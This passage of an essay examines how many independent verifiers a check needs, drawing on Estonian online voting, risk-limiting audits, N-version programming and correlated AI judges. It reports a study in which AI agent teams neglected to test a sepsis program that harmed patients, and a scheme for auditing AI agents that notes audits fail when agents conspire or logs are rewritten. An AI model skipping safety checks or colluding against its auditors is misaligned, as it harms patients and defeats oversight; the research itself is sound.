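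That rule fits badly with the case for a single verifier, who by definition acts on everyone's behalf. Põder had plenty of publicity, including the national broadcaster and a session of parliament, but he couldn't make anyone answer him. A later verifier can't settle the matter by examining all the votes either, because officials destroy the electronic ballot box and the keys once the complaints are over. So a verifier needs both a way to reach the public and someone with a duty to respond while the evidence still exists.

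### AI agents that check less in teams

Diekmann connected his dilemma with what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people to do less when others could act instead. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found something similar in AI agents. They compared single agents with teams of nine, a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model from Anthropic. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, where a missed case is fatal. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost per patient to $1,000, but they couldn't meet both.

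With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and five points or less for the other two models. Another AI model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent tested the finished program, whether any noticed that it harmed patients, and whether any tried to fix it. The Mythos Preview teams did each of these less often than the single agents did. Across the five models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap.

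Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, and neither did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by 26 points on average, about as much as replacing the team with a single agent, though results were uneven with two of the models. Combining a lead with a written safety specification from the manager was the most reliable arrangement and raised the share by 32 points.

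A second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, gave weaker support. The gap was only three points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the other models, and Opus 4.7 was the only model for which a lack of checking consistently explained part of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues studied no models from other companies. Their agents also had their own joint work to check, rather than someone else's claim, and they seem to have neglected checking because they kept to their assigned parts, not because they had weighed the effort against the benefit.

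The experiment is still a reason to name someone to run a universal check instead of just leaving it open to everyone. The scope of the assignment also matters. The safety lead had to answer for the whole system, wherever a problem arose, but Estonia's data auditor in 2023 had a contract and a list of procedures that, by Põder's account, did not cover the removal of votes before the count.

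## What makes verifiers independent of each other and of the party they check

A verifier can be independent of an election authority in three ways: in who chooses and pays it, in the tools it uses, and in the source of the records it checks. It can have any one of these without the other two. When Estonia's Conservative People's Party wanted its own auditors to check the 2023 online vote, it was asking for verifiers whom the authority hadn't chosen or paid. The Electoral Office pointed out that the official auditor used its own software and operating system, which is the second kind of independence. Neither kind would help if officials had altered the records before anyone checked them.

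Independence of interest depends on who appoints and pays the verifier. Suppose a political party sends an engineer, who runs the election authority's verification software on a file the authority gives her. She has every reason to report a fault but won't find one if the software skips a test or someone has doctored the file.

Independence of means depends on the verifier's software, hardware and reference data, and on the model family of any AI she uses. Employees of the authority who write a second verification program from scratch have this kind of independence. Their program may catch what the first one misses, but it reads the authority's records, and their employer can tell them to keep the result quiet.

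Evidence is independent if the prover could not have altered the records without anyone noticing. A certificate authority that reviews its own certificates with its own software has neither an independent reviewer nor independent software. But if it reads the certificates from public logs that other companies run, its evidence is still independent, because it can't first delete certificates that would reflect badly on it.

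Two auditors may both be independent of the authority but not of each other if they share a funder, run the same program, or work from the same incomplete copy of the data.

### The effective number of verifiers

Suppose each of n verifiers has the same chance p of missing a fault, and that we score a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. Each score has variance p(1 − p), which measures how much it varies by chance. If the verifiers are independent, their average score has variance p(1 − p)/n, which shrinks as n grows because one verifier's errors tend to cancel another's.

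Now suppose the errors of any two verifiers have correlation r, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that the two always err together. The variance of the total score gains a term r·p(1 − p) for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

The effective number of verifiers is the number of independent ones whose average would have the same variance:

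n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Statisticians use the same formula for surveys in which people from one neighbourhood tend to give similar answers.

| Verifiers | Effective number at r = 0.1 | At r = 0.5 | At r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.07 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 1.98 | 1.11 |
| No limit | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |

Nine verifiers whose errors have a correlation of r = 0.5 count as only 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can never raise the count above 1/r, which is 2. A correlation of 0.5 is high but not absurd. If each verifier misses 10% of faults, that correlation means that when one misses a fault, another has a 55% chance of missing it too.

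### Failures that strike every verifier at once

Engineers worry about correlated errors because backup systems often fail together. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention a common-cause failure in which an aircraft crashed because a single vibration affected all three redundant parts of a system. For verifiers, the common cause might be a bug in a program they all use, malware on both a voter's computer and the phone she uses to check her vote, or an audit checklist that omits a step.

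Let c be the share of faults that every verifier of a given kind misses for the same reason, and let q be each one's chance of missing any other fault. The chance that k such verifiers all miss a fault is

c + (1 − c)q^k.

The second term quickly approaches zero as k grows, but the first doesn't change. Suppose each verifier misses 10% of faults: the 5% that the shared software can't detect and about one in 19 of the rest. Then 5.3% of faults get past two verifiers, 5.01% get past three, and 5% get past even a thousand. Pairing one of these verifiers with another that uses unrelated tools would work better, even if the second missed 40% of faults, because only 4% would get past both.

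It is hard to know how large the shared part is. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply this model to AI systems that audit other AI systems. They consider reviewers who each miss 10% of faults, with a correlation of 0.44, so that nine are equivalent to two independent reviewers. If a common cause explains the whole correlation, 4.6% of faults will escape all nine, and adding reviewers won't help. But the correlation might arise because some faults are harder to find than others. In one model of that kind, only 0.9% escape all nine, and the figure keeps falling as reviewers are added. Comparing reviewers two at a time can't show which model is right, because their predictions differ only for groups of three or more.

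The effective number is therefore a good guide to the value of a majority vote, but it is less useful for a universal check, where one verifier who finds the fault is enough. The strength of that check depends on how many faults none of the verifiers find.

### Programs by different authors with the same mistakes

In the late 1970s computer scientists proposed that critical systems should run several separately written versions of a program and follow the majority, assuming that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in a 1986 paper. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After passing 200 tests, the programs ran on a million random cases alongside a reference program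 that the researchers trusted.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two cases. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on only about 127 cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program, including programs from different universities. One task was to tell whether three points lie on a straight line. More than one student checked whether the angle they formed was zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. Even the most experienced programmer of such systems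 made several of the same mistakes as others. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification caused the shared faults, since it had already been through an earlier experiment. They suspected that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone.

Supporters of the technique attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In the original paper, Knight and Leveson had cautioned that the result might not apply to other programs and didn't show that multiple versions were useless. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to prevent the shared faults. For software that must almost never fail, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*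 that no experiment can establish that versions fail independently.

AI has made extra versions of a program easy to produce, which has revived the question of whether separately written versions fail independently. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents from five systems, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry tests. On a million cases, at least two of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. When asked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the language or the agent often made no difference.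 Among pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same cases.

Using multiple versions still helped. When Ron and colleagues tried every possible trio of programs, majority voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 in a million. Voting removed the errors that only one program made, but the worst trios still failed 419 times because at least two members shared a mistake.

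Verifiers can catch errors that a majority vote would miss, because a single disagreement can start an investigation. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed, so about 92% of the trios contain at least one program that would have disagreed whenever the others were wrong. Only 68% of the trios had a perfect record under majority voting. A universal check therefore benefits from having several programs even if their errors are correlated, as long as somebody investigates every disagreement instead of siding with the majority.

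The 1986 specification covers only one programming problem. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have produced. When all the programs came from the same model, that share was below 30%.

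### Nine AI judges and two votes

Developers also use AI models to judge other models' answers, often choosing judges from different companies in the hope that their errors will cancel out. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine judges from seven model families. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

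The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and adding more judges like them could never raise that number above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. The panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same quality.

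Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. Two models from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, while models from different families averaged 0.39. The most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective number to 1.93, and asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94.

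Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the human labellers often disagreed too. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the nine judges counted as 1.99 independent ones in a second test, where they compared two answers and one was definitely better. Kohli also estimates that ten human labels count as between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, so people share errors too, though less than these models did.

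All nine judges are older models, but more recent evidence is similar. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that ten judges with downloadable weights count as 3.51 independent judges, and that using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds doesn't remove the shared errors. Both results concern short judgements about text, and correlations could differ in a long technical audit. Still, anyone who wants to count AI verifiers from several companies as independent should have to measure their errors first.

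### Auditors whom the polluter pays

Different tools don't help if the verifier doesn't want to find problems. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential must submit an audit every year. The auditors visit three times a year and take their own air and water samples, so they don't depend on the factory's instruments, but the factory chooses and pays them.

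*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with a state pollution regulator and 473 factories. About half the factories kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat visits earned up to 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

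The colleges also repeated readings at factories that had kept the usual system, to measure how honestly auditors reported under it. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for soot and other airborne particles, when 59% actually did. Nearly three-quarters of their readings fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Some auditors had probably skipped some samples, because factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost more than that to do properly.

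Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the factories where the new rules applied. The difference therefore came from the rules rather than from better auditors. The factories responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts.

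Duflo and colleagues changed several things together, so the Gujarat experiment can't show how much each contributed, or whether central payment would be enough without repeat checks. They doubt that some parts would work alone. For example, if factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with repeat visits. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect.

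The results also show that independence of interest matters most when the public can't repeat a check. If anyone can repeat it, as with an election's published tally, a bribed verifier does little harm. In Gujarat the public couldn't enter the factories, so nobody could contradict the auditor. The same would be true of an auditor with private access to an AI company's models. The repeat visits substituted for public access. The auditors' independence of evidence was also incomplete, because they arranged their visits in advance and a factory could run its filters harder on the day.

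### A scheme for grading independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that every audit of an AI agent (an AI system that acts with little supervision) should report a grade from 0 to 3 for each kind of independence. Their three scales, called principal, substrate and evidence, correspond closely to interest, means and evidence.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the audited agent | Who could still alter the evidence unnoticed |
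|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model, tools and hosting | The agent itself |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Some tools or hosting, with a different version of the model | The operator or the model's provider |
| 2 | An outside firm that the organisation pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, if it fabricates a record before committing to it |
| 3 | A regulator or other third party | No AI component, and the data arrive by a separate route | Someone who defeats the secure hardware |

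The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor appointed by a regulator therefore gets 0 if it uses the company's own model and relies on the agent's account of itself. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that a company needs to defeat only one kind of independence to get a good report it doesn't deserve, so strength in the others can't make up for a weakness. If the company won't disclose which model it uses, the middle grade can't be higher than 1.

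In a common arrangement, an internal audit team uses a second AI agent from the same model family as the first, and both agents rely on the provider's logs. In one model of this arrangement, the audit finds and reports 5.9% of the faults that the first agent missed and that left a trace in the logs. It finds none if the operator rewrites the logs or the two agents conspire.

The 5.9% comes from assuming that each agent misses 10% of faults, that 90% of those misses have a common cause, and that the team reports 60% of what its agent finds. The second agent then catches 9.9% of what the first missed, and 60% of 9.9% is 5.9%. Nobody has measured these values for real audits. When Ghanem and Al-Bander vary the share of misses with a common cause from 80% to 95% and the share of findings reported from 40% to 80%, the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation also leaves out any faults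 that the human team would find by its own tests, so it doesn't predict how well a real audit department would do. The finding that the audit misses rewritten logs depends only on the assumption that alterable logs would contain no sign of the change, not on these percentages.

The same model compares two ways to improve that audit. Hiring an outside firm that uses the company's AI model family, with records that nobody can alter unnoticed, raises detection of the hardest kind of fault to 8.9%. Keeping the internal team but giving it different AI models, a fixed checking program and well-protected records raises it to 51.6%. The ranking is plausible, but the 51.6% figure assumes that the new tools share very few errors with the old ones. Under a less generous assumption, it falls to 30.6%.

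The weakest-link rule is a sound warning, but it loses information. The improved internal team gets an overall grade of 1 because it belongs to the company, yet in the model it outperforms an audit with grade 2 on all three scales, which detects 45.8% of the hardest faults. Averaging the grades would be worse, because the average overstates the audit's protection in 92% of the possible combinations, while the lowest grade overstates it in 27%. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades and treat the overall one as a summary.

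The grades don't show how much of the evidence the auditor saw. A company that monitors web pages found that 74 of its 3,413 addresses had returned exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most its software would read. Its records of those pages were authentic, but each might cover only the beginning of its page. Ghanem and Al-Bander now ask auditors to state what each record includes and leaves out, which would have exposed the gap in Estonia's 2023 audit. The scheme also compares an auditor only with the party under audit. Two outside firms could both score well but rely on the same model, and so miss the same faults.

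### Ten groups and one program

Suppose ten groups check an election's tally. They include rival parties, a newspaper and several universities, and each pays its own costs. All ten download the election authority's verification software, run it on the authority's data and announce that the result is correct.

When ten groups check an authority using the authority's own software, their interests may be almost entirely independent, and the authority would have to silence all ten to hide a fault that the software had found. But because they share the software, their checks are close to those of a single verifier. If the software omits a test, or the authority has written it to display "valid" whatever the data contain, all ten will be wrong together. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, the ten would count as about 1.1 independent verifiers. The extra groups mainly guard against each other's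 slips, such as an incomplete download or a misread error message.

Whether the groups have independent evidence depends on what they are checking. The proof guards against incorrect totals, but not against ballots that the authority added before publishing the data. The authority could also have given different groups different records. Having ten groups helps here, because they can compare their copies.

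The best improvement is for one of the ten verifiers to write its own program from the published specification. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Catalogue of measures by the Confederation and cantons* (2023) includes a similar plan for online voting, with verification software that doesn't come from the system's manufacturer. The plan was still pending that August.

| What has gone wrong | Can ten groups with the authority's software find it? | Does it help if one group writes its own? |
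|---|---|---|
| The totals are false, and the software tests them properly | Yes | It isn't needed |
| The software omits a test or always reports success | Not by running it | Yes, if the new program includes the test |
| The authority gave groups different records | Yes, if they compare copies | No |
| The authority added ballots before publishing | No | No |

A second program could have the same gap as the first, as the 27 students' programs did, especially if the specification leaves out the test. The groups can look for such gaps by planting errors in a copy of the data, as Treier did in Estonia, and seeing which programs detect them. To look for added ballots, the groups would need the list of who voted and would have to ask some of the people on it whether they had voted.

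## Whether the public believes the verifiers

The argument's sixth premise is that most voters will believe the result even though they haven't run the check and couldn't follow it if they watched. Suppose the ten groups all find the tally correct, and one of them has used its own program. Most voters will hear of this only as a brief mention in the news, if at all.

### How much a voter must be able to check

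In their 2014 pamphlet, Benaloh and colleagues ask the least of voters, who can check for themselves, rely on a candidate or newspaper they trust, or just accept the official result. They note that the evidence from a risk-limiting audit may convince only voters who watched the audit or who trust someone who did. A voter who relies on a newspaper's check of an encrypted tally must likewise trust the newspaper.

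*I Know, Therefore, I Trust* (Romanov, Duenas Cid and Solvak, 2025) draws on the sociologist Anthony Giddens's idea that people who can't judge a system themselves rely on experts, and need to know only enough to decide which experts to trust. People deal with most complicated systems this way. Political parties can act as the experts for their supporters, who take cues from them about internet voting.

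Voters challenged the use of computerised voting machines in Germany's 2005 federal election. In 2009, the Federal Constitutional Court held that every citizen must be able to verify the central steps of an election "reliably and without any special prior technical knowledge". It reasoned that elections are the joint concern of all citizens, so monitoring them is the citizens' task too, and the state's duty to run them properly is not enough. The interior ministry had objected that nobody could expect ordinary people to verify everything, including the technical details. The court required only that citizens be able to verify the essential steps, above all the casting and counting of votes.

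The court then considered what might replace the citizen's own check, and rejected criminal penalties, secure storage and official tests of sample machines. Publishing the test reports and the source code would not replace that check either, because only specialists can evaluate them and they concern a stage long before the vote. A record that the voter can see and that people can count again would satisfy the court, such as a printout she inspects before casting her vote or a marked ballot that a machine scans.

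The court left open whether other technical methods could meet its standard, but in *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting*, Alon Gat takes the ruling to disqualify systems that rely on complex cryptography. This is a fair inference, since nobody can check a zero-knowledge proof without software. According to NDI's *The Constitutionality of Electronic Voting in Germany*, the ruling effectively ended electronic voting in Germany without banning it, and nobody has moved to adopt machines that would comply.

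The ruling concerns what citizens are entitled to, which may differ from what persuades them. It also doesn't require many people to check, and few Germans stay to watch a count. But anyone who does can understand it, so every group of voters has members who can verify it. With an encrypted tally, a group with no programmers has to trust an outsider.

### Checks that need no software

Gat wants to remove the need for programmers. He defines a voting system as having software-free verification if a voter can confirm in a reasonable time that the authority recorded her vote as she intended and that the total is the correct sum, even if an attacker controls all the software she uses.

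In his design, a transparent lottery machine in the booth draws a number for each voter. Her receipt shows this number beside the candidate she chose and earlier voters' numbers beside the other candidates, so nobody else can tell from it how she voted. The authority later publishes every number with its candidate, in lists of about 5,000 votes. A voter who distrusts her own devices can print the list for her area from a public computer in another city and find her number on it. The entries for each candidate carry consecutive serial numbers, so she can get each candidate's total by subtraction. She can then add a few dozen published subtotals to reach the national result.

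Gat assumes that the public would dismiss a single report of fraud, so he calculates the chance of at least ten. In his worst-case model, where each careful verifier has a 2% chance of finding her vote altered, 1,000 verifiers would find 20 altered votes on average, and the chance of ten or more is about 99.5%.

More verifiers are needed if the public won't believe a single report. A 95% chance of ten reports takes about 780 verifiers, compared with about 150 for one. But no evidence suggests that the public would ignore nine reports and believe ten. The calculation still assumes that the attacker switches about twice as many votes as he needs, which makes him much easier to catch.

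Gat postulates that a simpler check would persuade many more people to take part, but he hasn't tested this. Other systems give each voter a tracking code to look up, and designers often assume that voters find this more intuitive than cryptography. But Nissen, Kulyk and colleagues point out in *Design and Evaluation of Verifiable Voting Systems Based on Tracking Code Verification* that nobody had systematically evaluated whether voters trust these systems.

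Voters often misunderstand the existing checks. *Intelligo Ut Confido* describes a study in which people drew how they thought three voting systems worked. They concentrated on casting the vote and were unclear about the purpose of the verification features. In research on Selene, another verifiable system, people understood verification better after seeing a possible threat, such as vote manipulation. An election authority may be reluctant to teach voters this way, because it would have to show them how an election could go wrong.

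### Confidence among Estonia's online voters

The best evidence on whether verification raises confidence comes from Estonia. Solvak used six surveys of about 1,000 people each, which researchers carried out after elections between 2013 and 2019. The researchers asked people how confident they were that the authorities had correctly counted their own vote, and how confident they were about everyone else's. The table gives the share of online voters who answered "very confident".

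| Online voters | About their own vote | About other people's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't know they could verify | 49.6% | 35.0% |
| Knew they could verify | 67.8% | 52.5% |
| Knew, but hadn't verified | 66.2% | 52.4% |
| Knew, and had verified | 71.4% | 51.6% |

Solvak then adjusted for age, gender, income, education, computer literacy and internet use. People who knew about the check were still about 17 percentage points more likely to be very confident in both their own vote and other people's. Among those who had verified, the extra confidence was 7.6 points for their own vote, just short of statistical significance, and 3 points for other people's votes, which could easily be chance.

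The column on other people's votes matters more for the argument that a few verifiers are enough, because that argument requires most voters to trust an election that others have checked. Checking one's own vote seems to add nothing in that column. This is reasonable, since a voter who sees her own vote on her phone learns very little about her neighbours' votes.

Solvak concludes that verification works and suggests that publicising it would raise confidence even among people who never use it. He acknowledges that surveys taken once, after the election, can't show that knowing about the check caused the confidence. People who already like internet voting may instead pay more attention to how it works. Other research he cites finds that confidence in elections also depends on whether people's side lost, which party they support and how readily they believe in conspiracies, but he didn't adjust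 for these. The comparison also leaves out people who distrust internet voting so much that they vote on paper.

Even if awareness does raise confidence, these people may have been reassured just by knowing that a check existed. Hardly any of them had checked anything, and the survey didn't ask whether they had heard that others had. A dishonest authority could gain the same confidence by advertising a check that didn't work.

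### Trust in the state and trust in the system

Two more recent studies use surveys from after Estonia's 2021 local and 2023 parliamentary elections. In *State versus Technology*, Romanov, Duenas Cid and Leets compared technological trust with institutional trust. For the first, they asked how far people trusted online banking, shopping, tax returns and similar services. For the second, they asked about the government, parliament, president, courts, elections in general and Estonia's "e-state". Institutional trust was by far the better predictor of whether people trusted and used internet voting, and technological trust added only a little.

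If official institutions matter this much, verifiers may have little influence. People who trust the state would accept the result without them, and people who distrust it might not find good technology reassuring. But the comparison favours institutional trust, because someone who trusts elections in general and the e-state will almost by definition tend to trust an election the state runs online, while trust in online shopping is much less closely related.

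*I Know, Therefore, I Trust*, by Romanov, Duenas Cid and Solvak, compared 1,155 online and paper voters and found, by contrast, that trust in the government had no consistent effect on who voted online. Confidence that the system had counted everyone's online votes correctly mattered more, especially among people who rated their computer skills highly. In that group, the study's model predicts that 69% of confident people vote online, compared with 41% of those who aren't confident. Among people who rated their skills as poor, the figures are 36% and 22%, and the difference could be due to chance.

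The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. *State versus Technology* measures institutional trust using six components, only one of which is trust in the government. The other study also adjusts for trust in internet voting. If people trust internet voting because they trust the government, this adjustment would hide much of the government's influence.

The statistical tests in *I Know, Therefore, I Trust* also deserve caution. They allow for similarities among people surveyed after the same election, but the method needs many elections to work reliably, and the study covered only two. Some of the results therefore look implausibly precise. The study also defines "knowledge" as people's own rating of their computer skills, so someone confident with spreadsheets counts as knowledgeable even if she has never heard of a zero-knowledge proof.

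Neither study tests whether people believe verifiers. Romanov, Duenas Cid and Solvak left verification out because few people use it and it is unclear whether those who do are acting out of distrust or confirming trust they already have. Both studies also rely on correlations, so they can't show how a sceptic's trust would change if a verifier she respected reported no problems.

### Audits that look too small

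Officials often recommend audits to build trust. MIT Election Lab's *Election Audits* (2023), for example, states that they help promote voter confidence. But voters may distrust risk-limiting audits because they can check so few ballots. In Denver, where about 394,000 people voted in 2020, officials needed to sample only 523 ballots for a risk limit of 4%. In Kenya's 2017 presidential election, with 15.6 million votes, an audit could in the best case have reached a risk limit of 1% with a sample of 166 ballots.

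Dalela, Kulyk and Schürmann (2021), in *Voter Perceptions of Trust in Risk-Limiting Audits*, tested how people react to such numbers. They recruited 105 US residents online and described an imaginary election with about 3 million votes and a margin of up to 20%. They explained that officials would check a sample of ballots by hand, then asked participants whether this would strengthen their confidence in the result, and then how many ballots officials should check. Finally, they told participants the actual sample size and that the auditors were now 99% certain of the outcome, and asked the question about confidence again.

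| Would the audit strengthen your confidence? | Before hearing the sample size | After |
|---|---|---|
| Maybe or definitely yes | 70% | 44% |
| Maybe or definitely not | 17% | 45% |

A third of the participants changed their answer from positive to negative. The samples ranged from 51 to 2,372 ballots, but the median participant wanted to check 6.9% of the votes, or about 200,000. Twelve of the 83 people who gave a usable number wanted a full recount. Only five would have been satisfied with the number the audit required.

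This is closer to evidence of an effect than the Estonian surveys, because the same people answered before and after hearing the number. It still doesn't isolate the number's effect, because no comparison group answered twice without hearing it, and asking people to guess first may have made the true figure more surprising. The statement that the auditors were "99% certain" also slightly misstates what a 1% risk limit means, though a more accurate explanation would hardly have sounded more reassuring.

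Nobody in the experiment had really lost an election, so it can't show how supporters of a defeated candidate would react. The sample was also small and well educated, with 50 registered Democrats and 23 Republicans. But a drop from 70% to 44% is large enough to take seriously. Dalela and colleagues told people that the audit had succeeded, and many found this less convincing than the promise of an audit. Officials could respond by checking more ballots than the mathematics requires, which would take little extra work when the margin is wide. But even 10,000 ballots would have been far below what the median participant wanted, so officials would also need to explain why a small sample is enough.

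### One believed verifier for each group

None of this research measures how many verifiers are needed for public trust, so the rest of this section is inference from the pamphlet's idea that voters rely on verifiers of their own choice. If they do, each group whose acceptance matters needs at least one verifier that it believes and that could have exposed the fault.

In a hypothetical town, three groups matter: the winner's supporters, the loser's supporters, and a language minority that mostly follows its own newspaper. Four verifiers, each using its own software, run the universal check on the published tally, and all find it correct.

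| Verifier | Winner's supporters | Loser's supporters | Language minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor hired by the authority | Believe it | Don't | Don't |
| University team | Believe it | Don't | Don't |
| Engineer sent by the losing party | Don't | Believe her | Don't |
| Minority newspaper | Don't | Don't | Believe it |

The town needs only one of the four verifiers to detect a false tally, but it needs the engineer, the newspaper, and either the auditor or the university for all three groups to accept a correct one. The auditor and the university both convince only the winner's supporters, so once the university has reported, the auditor doesn't win over another group. Without the engineer and the newspaper, the town could bring in 20 more universities and still convince only the winner's supporters.

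The number of verifiers needed for trust therefore depends on how much the groups trust the same people. One retired judge could be enough if all three groups respected her and she had the skill to run the check. If no two groups believe the same verifier, the town needs one for each group.

A group may believe a verifier that is no use to it. If the newspaper had just run the authority's own faulty software, the minority would still believe the newspaper's report, but they would be right only by luck.

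Members of a real group don't always trust the same verifier. If only 70% of the losing candidate's supporters believe the party's engineer, a second verifier might persuade some of the rest, who then count as a separate group. It may also be hard to say which groups matter. A town can probably tolerate a handful of people who reject every result, but not a third of the electorate.

Researchers could test the idea by giving people the same report of a clean check, attributing it to different verifiers, and comparing how the winner's and the loser's supporters react. They would also need to add a second verifier whom a group already trusts, to see whether the addition really makes no difference.

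### What the losing side can check for itself

Supporters of the losing candidate have the most reason to doubt a result. When voters can check their own ballots, these supporters are also in the best position to find out whether someone stole the election by switching votes, because the switched votes would have been theirs.

Suppose a million people voted and the reported margin is 1%. A cheater who reversed the result must have switched just over 5,000 of the real winner's slightly more than 500,000 votes. Each of the real winner's voters who checks therefore has about a 1% chance of finding her vote altered, and if 300 of them check, there is a 95% chance that at least one will find an altered vote. In general, the losing side needs about 3/m verifiers of its own, where m is the margin as a fraction of the votes. This agrees with the earlier figure of 6/m for the whole electorate, since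 only about half of those verifiers would have voted for the candidate whose votes the cheater switched.

A losing party could organise this itself by picking several hundred supporters at random and asking them to check. It shouldn't rely only on its activists, because a cheater might recognise them and leave their votes alone. The calculation again assumes that people who check an altered vote notice the change and report it.

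A voter who says her phone showed the wrong name has no proof that officials or a court could accept, but her party's other supporters may believe her. That trust makes a clean result more persuasive within the party, since hundreds of its own people checked and found nothing wrong. It also makes false accusations more dangerous, because a few liars could convince the party that someone had stolen the election. These checks also can't reveal ballots that someone added for the other side.

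### Groups that believe no verifier

A sceptic may object that some voters will reject any verifier who reports a result they dislike. If their own party's engineer finds the tally correct, they will decide that someone bribed her.

Some evidence supports part of this objection. The Loop's *What citizens think threatens election integrity* discusses survey research in Austria and Germany, where the risk that anyone will manipulate the casting or counting of votes is extremely low. People there who think fraud is likely are much more likely to doubt elections overall, and their fears don't match the real risk. Germany's count meets its constitutional court's standard that any citizen be able to watch and understand it, so meeting that standard doesn't guarantee belief either. But believing that fraud is likely and doubting elections are nearly the same attitude, so the link between them explains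 little. The finding also doesn't show how these people would react if someone they trusted had checked the count.

According to Bayes' theorem, a verifier's clean report should reassure a sceptic only to the extent that she thinks the verifier would be less likely to give one if there had been fraud. Take a voter who thinks there is a 50% chance of fraud. She expects the authority's auditor to approve every honest election and 90% of fraudulent ones. His approval lowers her estimate only to about 47%.

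The voter thinks her own party's engineer is biased the other way. She expects the engineer to approve the tally only half the time even after an honest election, and only 5% of the time after a fraudulent one. If the engineer approves it, her suspicion should fall to about 9%. A verifier who wanted to find fraud and didn't is therefore more persuasive than a neutral one who approves nearly everything. Estonia's Conservative People's Party was asking for such a verifier in 2023.

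The calculation fails for a voter who decides afterwards that the engineer must be corrupt. She now thinks the engineer would have approved the tally whether or not there was fraud, so she learns nothing from the approval. The objection is correct for such voters, because they can dismiss every further verifier in the same way, and no number of verifiers will be enough.

It is unclear how many voters would reject any verifier. In the experiment by Dalela and colleagues, 17% said before hearing the sample size that an audit would not strengthen their confidence, but some of them may already have been fully confident. Voters who would reject any verifier may also be hard to tell apart from those who have never had a verifier of their own. An authority can find out only by letting every group send its own.

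Choosing the verifiers before the election would help. If each party names its own and agrees what she will test, its leaders can't easily disown her when they see the result. A party that refuses to name anyone has a weaker complaint later, at least in the eyes of voters who haven't made up their minds. A party's supporters may still reject its verifier's report.

The Federal Constitutional Court wanted election procedures to be open to public checks so that citizens could rule out or correct manipulation and refute unjustified suspicion. Citizens can refute a suspicion without persuading the person who holds it. If the losing party's engineer has confirmed the tally and anyone can repeat her calculation, a supporter who still claims fraud has to explain why nobody can point to the error.

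## How many verifiers AI compute would need, and who they must be

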